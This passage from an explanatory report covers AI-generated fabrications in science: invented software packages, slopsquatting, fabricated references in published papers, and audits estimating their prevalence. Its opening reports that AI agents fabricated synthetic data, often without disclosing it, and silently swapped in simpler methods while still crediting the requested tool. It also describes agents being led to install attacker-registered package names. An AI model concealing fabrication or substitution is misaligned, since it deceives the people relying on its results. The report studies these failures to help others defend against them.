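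| Outcome | With the instructions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task with synthetic data | 36 of 63 | 35 of 63 |
| Did not disclose the fabrication | 13 of 63 | 2 of 63 |

Removing the pressure to finish made the agents far more open about fabricating data but barely reduced how often they did it. Yang and colleagues write that every model generated synthetic data in all three tasks. Their counts contradict this, since 27 of the 63 runs under pressure did not end with synthetic data. All seven models may still have generated it at least once.

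An agent may also write its own version of a missing function. This is harmless if the replacement does the same calculation, or if the agent clearly reports the change. But an agent that can't install DESeq2, a Bioconductor package that finds genes whose activity differs between groups, might run a simple t-test instead. The output can have the same columns, so if the report still credits DESeq2, a reader has no reason to suspect the substitution. In a related test that gave models the chance to quietly use a simpler method than the one requested, Yang and colleagues recorded misconduct in only 1 of 21 runs. Undisclosed changes of method may be rarer than made-up data, but 21 runs is a small sample.

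*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on much longer tasks. Agents received raw data and a description of the methods from 20 published biology studies and could install software as needed. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the requested results. A language model then reviewed the failures. Software installation problems and synthetic or placeholder output were both more common in the lowest-scoring attempts, although the analysis doesn't show that one led to the other.

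### When someone registers the name

An invented package stops a program only until somebody registers its name. In *npx Confusion*, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido describes running a command from the documentation of a real database tool. npm returned a "404 Not Found" error because nobody had published the package that the documentation mentioned. If somebody had registered the name, the same command would have offered to install that person's package, and the prompt would not have shown whether it was safe.

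In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced one invented name, react-codeshift, through public code. It combines the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, much as a chimeric reference combines two papers. The name first appeared in October 2025, when a developer added 47 model-written "skills", which are instruction files for AI agents, to a public repository. By January 2026, copying had spread this one error to 237 repositories, as it can spread a wrong identifier between databases. Nearly all were direct copies, including about 100 that kept the same file path, and one was a Japanese translation.

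Eriksen registered the name with a harmless placeholder. After the usual burst of automatic downloads on the first day, the package received one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, but it is impossible to tell from download counts whether they came from agents, people or late security scans.

Attackers could register package names that models invent, a practice known as slopsquatting. Churilov found that somebody had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. One of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Most of the others may be harmless, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

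Agents can also pick up unclaimed names from documentation. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (2026) reports that researchers found these names on 120 web domains, in files that sites publish for AI agents. According to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026), the researchers registered one of the names, and a large company's agent contacted their server in less than an hour. Some of these names may be outdated rather than invented, but the risk is the same. None of these documented cases involved a scientific package.

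### Lockfiles, allow-lists and registry checks

Checking that a package exists before installing it, as is usually advised, can fail to catch a wrong name. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of model inventions, and all four existed on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model might suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The PDF tool is `tabula-py`, whereas `tabula` formats text tables and was last updated in 2012.

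This is the software equivalent of a misassigned identifier, and the remedy is similar. The user should compare the package's description and author with what they wanted, preferably starting from the tool's own website. The release date and download count can also help, because a package that appeared last week is unlikely to be the established tool a model described.

Two other defences limit what a program can install:

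- A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, often with a digital fingerprint of its contents. Colleagues who install from it get the same software, even if someone later changes the package. But if the first user chose the wrong package, everyone else gets the wrong one too.
- An allow-list restricts installation to packages that someone has approved. It has to list individual packages. The one in BixBench3 approved whole registries, which suits a benchmark but would let an agent install anything on PyPI.

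PyPI and npm do not review first-time uploads, whereas CRAN and Bioconductor review new packages before accepting them. An attacker would therefore find it harder to exploit an invented R package name, provided the user installs only from those last two registries.

Changes to the model only partly solve the problem. In the comparison of defences on eight models, giving them relevant package names from a database reduced the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. Spracklen and colleagues cut one DeepSeek model's rate from 16.1% to 2.7% by retraining it on valid answers, but its score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names as the model writes them. But any method that accepts every registered name will also accept names that attackers have registered.

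None of these measures checks whether the code does the right calculation. Ang and colleagues recommend testing generated code on representative data and recording its dependencies explicitly. A test on five numbers with a known trimmed average would expose the ignored `trimmed` argument, whereas a lockfile would only keep package versions consistent, so colleagues would reproduce the error.

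## How fabricated references entered particular papers

A journal can publish a reference to a nonexistent paper without triggering an error, unlike a program, which stops when it can't find a package. In September 2025, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published such references in a commentary on meningeal lymphoid structures, clusters of immune cells in the membranes around the brain. Public databases had no record of most of the commentary's dozen or so references, and PNAS retracted it on 6 July 2026.

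李 and 梅 (2026) summarise the retraction notice in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault?"). The commentary's two authors had PubMed IDs for the papers they wanted to cite. They used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to turn these into formatted references, and submitted the result without checking it. They also made the commentary's first figure with an AI tool, which PNAS forbids.

### Turning numbers into references

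This task doesn't require a language model, because a PubMed record already contains every part of the reference. For *Glymphatics and meningeal lymphatics unlock the brain-immune code* (2025), a paper on a related subject, the record gives the journal (*Immunity*), date, volume (58), issue (5), pages (1040–1051) and DOI. A simple program can fetch these fields and put them in the order a journal requires, as PubMed's "Cite" button and free reference managers such as Zotero do.

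A model that works from memory has much less information to use. A PubMed ID roughly indicates when a paper was published, but not its subject. The model has to identify the paper from its ID, and GPT-4o rarely managed the similar task of identifying a term from its ontology code. A commentary also tends to cite recent research, some of which may have appeared after the model's training data ended.

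The format of a reference, however, is easy to reproduce. If the draft or the conversation shows that the subject is the ageing brain, the model can supply suitable authors, a title and a journal to go with any number. Copilot can search the web, so it may have had access to the right records here and not used them.

The authors presumably started with correct identifiers and replaced them with false descriptions. If they had kept each PubMed ID next to its reference, anyone could have looked up the ID and compared the titles, as curators compare an ontology code with its label.

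Formatting references is safer when the model receives their details instead of a number. *UK Supreme Court Ruling* declares that Braich used ChatGPT to draft a reference list from titles, authors, DOIs and web pages that Braich supplied, so the model only had to rearrange text. Braich still checked, corrected and completed every reference afterwards.

That was sensible, since models can change a list they are only supposed to copy, as GPT-4 did with lists of genes. An anonymous anecdote in the comments on Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, describes the same kind of error. The commenter says they asked a model to convert a bibliography from one citation style to another, and it added references to works that did not exist. The commenter caught them before publication, but only after a draft had gone out, and the peer reviewers had not noticed them.

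Retraction Watch's *Controversial comet theory struck by two new retractions* (2026) describes a paper whose author blamed its faulty citations on a decision to "rely on AI" when formatting them. A reader had alerted the publisher, PLOS, to the problem. The retraction notice lists citations that don't support the statements they accompany, along with concerns about the methods and data. Formatting can garble a reference, but it doesn't normally change which paper is cited, so it is probably not the whole explanation.

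### Asking a chatbot for sources

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, develops methods for spotting fabricated papers. In early 2026, Google Scholar notified him that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited his work. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, reports that he did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint.

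The dental paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate carbon emissions from dental practices. Brett Duane, one of its authors, told *Nature* that the team had also used ChatGPT to help find potentially relevant references, and had "independently reviewed and verified" them all. Duane described the Cabanac reference as a corrupted citation that came from a model's suggestion and was inadvertently added during drafting.

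These two statements can both be true if the reference entered the manuscript without going through the check. That can easily happen when authors check suggestions as they arrive and then keep editing. Checking the finished list just before submission would have covered this reference too.

Cabanac reported the problem in January on PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published papers. In March the journal corrected the reference to cite the preprint. Duane says the error did not affect the paper's conclusions. Cabanac discovered the error only because the garbled title was close enough to the real one for Google Scholar to connect it with him. A reference with an entirely new title might not produce an alert for anyone.

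The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published an article on AI in the pharmaceutical industry in September 2025 and retracted it the following May. Retraction Watch's *Ethics journal retracts paper by high school student* (2026) reports that the sole author confirmed to the journal that he was a high school student and agreed to the retraction. According to the retraction notice it quotes, he had relied on generative AI to "identify and understand" his sources and had not checked them.

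A model asked to help an author "understand" a paper that does not exist can produce a convincing summary of it, and an author who works from that summary will put its invented findings into the text. Replacing the reference would not correct those findings. Trying to open each paper would have prevented the problem by showing which ones did not exist.

### One reference, element by element

Naddaf and Quill also analyze a reference that an AI model generated during a 2025 experiment. The cited paper does not exist, but almost every part of the reference is real or plausible.

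| Element | What the model wrote | Why it looks right |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Schleider, Abel and Weisz | Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenagers' mental health, and the other two have published with Schleider |
| Title | "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions" | The authors' real titles contain some of the same words |
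| Journal | *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* | The journal exists and publishes reviews of this kind |
| Year and volume | 2022, volume 18 | The volume fits the year |
| Pages | 351–378 | The range is plausible for that volume |
| DOI | 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-102012 | It begins like the journal's other DOIs, but leads to no publication |

Each element of a reference makes the next one easier to predict. Once a model has written "Schleider", the names of Schleider's co-authors become more likely, and so do words from their titles. The phrase "current status and future directions" would suit a review article on nearly any subject, and a review in clinical psychology could well appear in this journal. The start of the DOI follows from the journal's name, but the last twelve digits can't be predicted from the rest of the reference. A model that hasn't memorised them has to guess,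 and in this case there was no real DOI to memorise.

Expert knowledge does little to help a reader spot a reference like this. A psychologist who knows Schleider's work would expect such a review to exist and might feel sure of having seen it. A quick web search can also mislead, because it can return real papers by the same authors with similar titles.

To check suspicious references for their feature, *Nature*'s reporters tried the link or DOI, then searched the web, and then looked in the cited journal's archives. The archives are the most reliable check because a journal's table of contents for a given volume should list everything in it. A real reference can have a mistyped DOI, and a search engine can miss a real paper.

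References to real papers can also contain false details. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three mental health disorders. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were fabricated, and 45% of the others contained errors, often in the DOI. An author who used these lists would therefore have had to correct or replace about 56% of the references. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models with web search probably do better.

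### Polishing, redrafting and translating

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, told 林 (2026) in an interview for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI creating a crisis in biomedical research?") that he had used a chatbot to polish the wording of a commentary. He knew that chatbots hallucinate, so he checked all the citations and went through several rounds of revision. The journal's editor then queried a reference to a paper that did not exist. The chatbot had added it, and Topaz's checks had missed it.

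Topaz told MedPage Today (2026) that he was "deeply embarrassed". The experience led him to search 2.5 million published papers for similar references.

Polishing a manuscript with a chatbot is risky because the author isn't expecting new content. A chatbot given a whole manuscript usually rewrites it, and can change the references as well as the wording. After each round, the author would have to check the references again or compare the new list with the old one, which a program can do quickly. Leaving the reference list out of the text given to the chatbot is even simpler, although the chatbot could still insert a citation in a sentence.

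A paper on mental health after bowel surgery in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* had 14 references, 12 of which did not exist. Its sole author told Retraction Watch that she had collected her real sources in a reference manager, but had also used AI tools to refine her drafts, and each refinement led to hallucinated references. She said she deleted some and kept others to verify later, in case they were real but hard to find, then mistakenly submitted a version that still contained them.

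When Retraction Watch asked for the correct references, she first sent a list of 21, of which the reporters could verify only four. She later sent a list of 25, all of which appeared to be real. She said that the article's content and claims would stay the same, but readers probably cannot rely on that without checking each claim against its new source. References added after the text was written can support a claim, but they cannot show that the author based the claim on them.

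Fabricated references can also enter a paper more innocently, through translation. Chris Graf, research integrity director at Springer Nature, told *Nature* that some authors have documented how a translation tool introduced the errors and shown that the rest of the paper is sound. In such cases the publisher corrects the paper. More often, Graf said, fabricated references reflect broader problems with the content.

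A title can change if software translates it into another language and back. "Greening of the Earth and its drivers" might return as "Global greening and its causes", and a search for that exact title would find nothing, even though the author may have read the real paper and cited it for the right reason. A badly translated reference can therefore look fabricated until somebody checks the other fields. The DOI, for example, would still lead to the real paper if the translation left it unchanged.

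### Past authors, reviewers and editors

In October 2025 *China Population and Development Studies* published a paper on falling fertility in Hong Kong. At least 20 of the paper's 61 references appeared not to exist. The first of its six authors was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong. The corresponding author, Paul Yip, said the student had used AI to help with the references and had not checked the result. According to Engineering Review, Yip learned of the problem only after the allegations spread online.

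"Help with referencing" could mean finding sources or formatting them, so it is unclear how the fabricated references entered this paper. Five co-authors put their names on it without noticing them. Co-authors often divide up the work, and each may assume that whoever compiled the reference list has read the papers on it.

According to *Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong* (Bai, Yip and colleagues, 2025), the journal received the manuscript on 8 March, received a revised version on 10 September and accepted that version the next day. The journal had six months to notice the false references if they were in the original manuscript, but only one day if they were added in the revision.

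The journal initially defended the paper, according to the headline of The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). By mid-November it had added a note saying it was investigating, and in December it retracted the paper. In the retraction note, the journal acknowledged that its editorial office had overlooked checking the references, according to VnExpress' *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found*. The university's investigation confirmed that AI had generated nonexistent references, and Yip stepped down as associate dean. The Standard's *HKU professor steps down after probe finds AI-generated fake references* reports that the authors had not declared the use of AI.

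Peer reviewers mostly judge a paper's argument and methods, and they rarely look up every reference. The reviewers of the bowel surgery paper missed a reference list that was almost entirely false. An earlier review of the evidence found errors of some kind in about a quarter of references in medical papers, which Topaz takes as a sign that peer reviewers don't routinely check them. Not checking did less harm when the typical error was a wrong page number, because the cited paper still existed and a reader could usually find it.

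The retraction notice for the *Journal of Medical Ethics* paper cites evidence of peer review manipulation, which the publisher declined to explain. The fake references came to light through an article in another journal, *Bioethics*, according to Leiter Reports' *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026).

Some journal editors have published false references in their own papers. Three editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* wrote an editorial in which at least nine of 31 references did not exist or listed the wrong journal or authors. Retraction Watch reports that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted it about six months later because the editors' explanations had not resolved its concerns. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) describes a paper whose last author was the journal's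 editor-in-chief. That paper criticised PubPeer as open to misuse and cited an article falsely attributed to Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch.

The problem in the bowel surgery paper came to light when a psychologist at an English hospital tried to read two of the cited papers and couldn't find them. Jessica Waite, the hospital's librarian, looked in the journal issues where they should have been and found different articles. She then searched for the paper's other references. She used the same method as the last step in *Nature*'s check, which required no knowledge of the subject.

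People named in false references may never hear about them. The editor-in-chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* told Sarah Richardson, a professor who had already seen invented citations in students' work, about one involving her own work. The editor had decided that the scholars concerned should know, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026).

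## How many fabricated references the literature contains

Two large audits in 2026 reached very different totals for the fabricated references in published research. Maxim Topaz and his colleagues found 4,046 in about 2.5 million biomedical papers published over three years. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated that 146,932 appeared in 2025 alone, across four large repositories. One of the four was PubMed Central, the archive Topaz's team searched. For that archive, Zhao's team estimated 8,140 in August 2025, about twice what Topaz's team found in the whole three years.

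Topaz's team looked for individual references that it could show to be false, while Zhao's team measured how much the share of references matching no known paper has risen since ChatGPT's release.

### Checking references one at a time

Topaz and colleagues published their audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covers the open access part of PubMed Central from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports totals of 2,471,758 papers and 125,615,773 references. The team checked only the 97.1 million references (77%) that had an identifier, either a PubMed ID or, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), a DOI.

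CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure, which was largely automatic:

1. Look up the identifier in PubMed or Crossref, a registry of DOIs, and retrieve the record it belongs to.
2. Compare that record with the title and other details printed in the citing paper.
3. Pass any mismatch through a series of filters that remove false alarms, such as abbreviated titles.
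4. Search for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and OpenAlex, a free index of research papers.

If none of the four contained the title, the team classified the reference as fabricated. If the cited paper existed but the identifier belonged to a different paper, the team recorded a reference error.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
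| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 |

The share of papers with fabricated references rose about tenfold. News reports often give a twelvefold rise, but that figure counts references rather than papers, as Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out. There were about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023, 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

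The University of Eastern Finland, where one of the team works, reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers. Many of the papers were only months old, though, and perhaps nobody had reported them.

The team estimated the system's precision at 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references may not be fabricated. The team did not estimate recall, so the number of fabricated references the system missed is unknown. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. She noted that the team had validated its approach on 500 records but said the letter left out considerable detail about the methods.

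### Measuring the excess

Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers posted or published from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from PubMed Central and three repositories of preprints (papers that authors post before peer review): arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The researchers did not try to show that any particular reference was false.

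Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, set out the steps:

1. Extract the title of each reference, leaving out the 18.2% of references that have none.
2. Search for the title in OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another free index. Titles count as the same if they differ by at most three single-character edits, and two looser rules allow for missing subtitles and small differences in wording. This step matched 95.1% of references.
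3. Have GPT-4o-mini discard news articles, reports and other non-academic sources and extract garbled titles again. After a second search, 1.54% of references remained unmatched.
4. Search Google Scholar. A reference passes if the paper itself is listed or if the title appears in at least three other records, because Google Scholar also lists some works only because another paper cites them.

These searches still miss some real papers, such as those in small journals that the databases do not cover. The team therefore used the share of unmatched references in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, as a baseline. Suppose 1,000 of every million references were unmatched that month and 3,700 of every million in August 2025. The team would attribute the excess of 2,700 per million, or 0.27%, to fabrication, without identifying which references were fabricated.

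A regression makes the comparison fairer by adjusting for where the cited papers were supposedly published:

U = α + ε + γ + η

U is 1 if a reference is unmatched and 0 if it is matched. The constant α sets the general level, γ is the effect of the cited journal or conference, ε is the change in the unmatched rate since November 2022, and η is what remains unexplained. Multiplying ε by the number of references in a month gives the estimated number of fabricated ones.

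| Repository | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The SSRN rate needs the most caution. Its two figures imply only about 40,000 references in August, a tenth of SSRN's monthly average since 2020, so the rate may describe an unusual subset.

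The data end in August 2025, so the team estimated the full-year total of 146,932 by fitting an exponential curve to the monthly counts and extending it over the last four months.

### Why the totals differ

Topaz's team searched an average of about 66,000 papers a month. At the rate it measured for the last quarter of 2025, it would have found about 340 fabricated references in a typical month. The August figure of 8,140 is 24 times as high, a wider gap than a comparison of one month with three years suggests.

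The choice of papers can't explain this. Both teams used the open access part of PubMed Central, and both sets of papers contain about three million references a month, or 51 per paper. Neither team's definition of a fabricated reference includes one that gives a real title with the wrong authors.

Sampling error is also far too small to explain it. Zhao and colleagues processed a random 10% of the PubMed Central papers, and this sample contains about 280,000 references a month. If 8,140 of those were fabricated, the rate would be nearly 3%, not 0.27%, so the team must have found an excess of about 800 and multiplied it by ten. Chance would change a count of 800 by around 4%, or somewhat more because fabricated references cluster in particular papers.

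Baseline drift is a more serious concern. The method assumes that real references fail to match as often in 2025 as they did in 2022. But new papers take time to reach the databases, so a 2025 paper that cites other 2025 papers may have more unmatched references even if they are all real. Errors in publishers' data could have the same effect. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined 828 suspicious references in computing education papers and found that 229 were correct in the printed paper and wrong only in the publisher's database. If such errors became more common after 2022, the excess method would count the increase as fabrication.

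A manual check limits how large the drift can be. The predicted share of unmatched references that are fabricated is the excess divided by the sum of the excess and the baseline. In the example above, that is 0.27 ÷ 0.37, or 73%. Eight students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each repository, without using language models, and their results agreed with the predictions within the margin of error. If drift explained the 24-fold gap, only about three of the 100 references from PubMed Central would have been fabricated, but the students found far more. Drift could still account for perhaps a quarter of the estimate, because a sample of 100 references leaves a wide margin of error and a careful search can still miss an obscure paper.

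The most likely explanation is that Topaz's team checked only references with identifiers. If fabricated references were as common among the other 23%, including those would raise the count by less than a third. They are probably more common there, because a paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article argues that authors rarely supply PubMed IDs, and that publishers or PubMed Central usually add them by searching for the cited paper. Such a search should normally find nothing for a fabricated reference, so the audit could catch the reference only if somebody had attached the wrong identifier to it.

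About 760,000 references a month have no identifier, and only roughly 1 in 100 of them would have to be fabricated to close the gap.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 fabricated references in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. At most 33 had a working identifier or link that led to a different paper. If the share were the same in biomedicine, checking only references with identifiers would explain a threefold gap and leave an eightfold one unexplained. The share may well be smaller in biomedicine, where publishers add many of the identifiers, but nobody has measured it.

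Low recall could explain the rest of the gap. Topaz's system filters out false alarms, and such filters usually discard some true cases too. If low recall were the only cause of the gap, recall would have to be about 4%, which seems implausibly low. If a third of fabricated references carried identifiers, recall would have to be about 12%. A manual check of 2,000 references without identifiers from 2025 papers would help test the higher estimate, which implies that about 20 of them should be fabricated.

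Paper-level data also give a reason to doubt the higher estimate. A rate of 0.27% and an average of 51 references per paper imply one fabricated reference for every seven papers. Yet Zhao and colleagues report that the share of PubMed Central papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by only 1.4 percentage points. Even if papers with higher unmatched shares added another percentage point, each newly affected paper would need about six fabricated references on average to produce that rate. Either a minority of papers contain most of the fabricated references, or the paper-level figure includes earlier months with lower rates, or the estimate of 8,140 is too high.

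The excess method gives a better estimate of the scale of the problem, but it can't identify the papers that publishers need to correct. Topaz's method produces a list of such papers, although the list is incomplete.

### Estimates from journals and conferences

A third estimate comes from *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software to publishers. Naddaf and Quill report that the company sampled just over 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers per month from each of five large publishers. Its software gave each publication a risk score, based partly on errors that two AI models had made in 20,000 synthetic papers. *Nature*'s reporters then checked the 100 most suspicious publications. They found at least one reference to a nonexistent work in 65 and only genuine references in 22, and could not decide about the other 13.

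If the rate of 65 in 4,000 held across the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected. This assumes that all other publishers have the same rate as these five. The true number is probably higher, because smaller publishers have fewer resources for checking references, and because nobody followed up on a few hundred more publications in the sample that had some risk of containing fabricated references.

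In the *Nature* sample itself, 1.6% of publications were affected, about seven times the share Topaz's team found in biomedical papers for 2025. The sample covers every subject, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is further evidence that checking only references with identifiers misses most affected papers.

Several other counts come from computer science, where conferences publish much of the research:

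- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language processing. They checked only references that mention one of these conferences or arXiv, so their figures are a lower bound.
- Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, checked 2.2 million references in papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security.
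- Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, report a scan by GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software. These are the 100 references that Ansari classified.
- Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, checked accepted papers from NeurIPS and three other conferences with their own free software.
- Denny and colleagues studied computing education. They counted a reference as fabricated only if it contained information they could show to be false.

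| Source | What it covers | Result | Seller of checking software involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers | 0.22% of papers in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Four repositories | About 147,000 references in 2025 | No |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five publishers, all subjects, 2025 | At least 1.6% of publications | Yes, Grounded AI |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 0.28% of papers in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 | No |
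| Badalova and Mayr, citing the organisers | Final versions of papers accepted by ACL 2026 | More than 100 papers | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | 0.89% of papers in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 | No |
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 papers at NeurIPS 2025 | 53 papers (1.1%) | Yes, GPTZero |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | About 5% of papers, each with two or more | No |
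| Naddaf and Quill | Submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference | About 1,000 manuscripts flagged, confirmed number undisclosed | Yes, GPTZero |
| Denny and colleagues | SIGCSE Technical Symposium 2026 | 2.3% of papers | No |

Nothing in the table suggests that companies selling checking software exaggerated the problem, although they benefit if it looks large. For NeurIPS 2025, GPTZero's figure of 1.1% is well below the 5% in the independent study.

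That disagreement, over the same conference in the same year, shows how much the count depends on the definition and the software. Russinovich and colleagues also count references to real papers with substantially wrong author lists, which a search for the title alone would not flag. Zhao and colleagues consider such references relatively few, based on an earlier estimate, but evidence from computing education suggests they may be common. Of the 30 fabricated references that Denny and colleagues found there, 17 combined a real title with false details, always including at least one false author. The *Lancet* audit and the excess method would both miss most references of this kind.

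Software flags many sound references, so its flags can't be used as a count of fabricated ones. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 flagged references, and only 739 proved invalid. Sakai and colleagues confirmed fabricated references in 295 of 2,950 flagged papers. When Badalova and Mayr tested five free programs on 104 references, the one built by Russinovich and colleagues caught 32 of the 33 faulty references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. The NeurIPS study used a stricter definition than this test, so its false-alarm rate should be lower. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026), a second audit of AI survey papers, re-examines its own first version.

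Invalid references also existed before chatbots. The 0.89% that Xu and colleagues found for 2020 to 2024 includes three years in which hardly anyone could have used a chatbot. If that is the normal rate, it accounts for more than half of the affected papers in 2025. At the language conferences, the number of affected papers rose much more steeply, from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. More than half of the 275 were at EMNLP, the last of the three conferences to meet that year. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. With numbers this small, one careless paper can change the trend, but every count that compares years shows an increase.

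### Where fabricated references appear

Zhao and colleagues found that most of the affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Similarly, in the *Lancet* audit, 91% of affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and 246 papers had three or more. The worst example CIDRAP describes is a 2025 paper on diverting urine after surgery, in which 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. Those 18 credited real urologists and fit the paper's narrow subject.

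Fabricated references are harder to notice when they are spread thinly across many papers. If one reference in a list of 50 is fabricated, a reviewer who looks up five at random has only a 10% chance of picking it.

Fabricated references are also more common where authors seem to use AI to write. Zhao and colleagues ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on about 127,000 arXiv abstracts. Subfields with more AI-like abstracts had higher rates of fabricated references. The correlation was 0.44, so AI use statistically accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. A different detection method gave a correlation of 0.36. The same link held for individual papers. It is consistent with chatbots supplying the references, but it could also arise because authors in a hurry both use chatbots and check their references less carefully.

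Papers with fabricated references tend to come from less experienced researchers. On arXiv, their last authors, who are often the senior members of a team, had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. In PubMed Central the difference was 27%. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of fabricated references. A larger team has more people who might notice a strange reference, although the five co-authors on the Hong Kong fertility paper did not.

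The fabricated references tend to credit prominent researchers. Their author names are 22% less likely than those in real references to belong to an identifiable researcher. When a name does match one, that researcher has on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers credited in comparable real references, and is somewhat more likely to have a male name. Models probably reproduce the names that appear most often in their training data. Part of the difference may also come from the method. The team built each profile from papers under the same name, so a made-up author with a very common name could match a profile that combines several people. The team limited this by counting only papers on related subjects.

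Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references in arXiv submissions pass moderation. By August 2025, the estimated rate of fabricated references was 2.2% in manuscripts the moderators rejected, several times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators seldom review reference lists and reject papers mostly for other reasons, so the 78.8% estimate doesn't measure how well they can spot fabricated references.

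Journals check papers more closely than preprint servers do, but 85.3% of the fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints were still there when the papers appeared in PubMed Central. According to Naddaf and Quill, however, Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers stop a large proportion. Both findings can be true because the 85.3% comes from 2,241 preprints that a journal eventually published and leaves out every manuscript that journals rejected. Journals may reject many papers with fabricated references and still fail to correct the references in those they accept.

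In PubMed Central, the rate of fabricated references was markedly lower in the tenth of journals with the most highly cited papers and markedly higher in the bottom tenth. Between these extremes, it varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the cases in his audit were concentrated in large open access journals and publishers. But the audit covered only open access papers, so it can't show whether subscription journals have lower rates.

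Topaz's team was particularly worried about review articles, because doctors rely on them. Fabricated references appeared in 16.7 of every 10,000 reviews, compared with 10.6 of every 10,000 other papers. But reviews usually have much longer reference lists, which may explain the whole difference. A rate per reference would show whether review authors are less careful.

### Causes other than chatbots

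Neither audit can show how a particular reference came to be false. Topaz and colleagues list three possible causes: uncritical use of AI tools, intentional misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts or places on the author list. They found a pattern that suggests a paper mill in one surgical journal, where 11 papers from 2025 had the same two core authors. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as varied as gene-editing diagnostics, nanovaccines and gut bacteria.

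Zhao and colleagues argue that fabricated references are spread too thinly across papers for a few bad actors to be the main source. The surgical papers weaken that argument, because they average 1.4 fabricated references each, the same as the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit as a whole. A paper mill can therefore produce a thin spread too. Paper mills also use language models, so increases in paper-mill activity and AI use may partly overlap.

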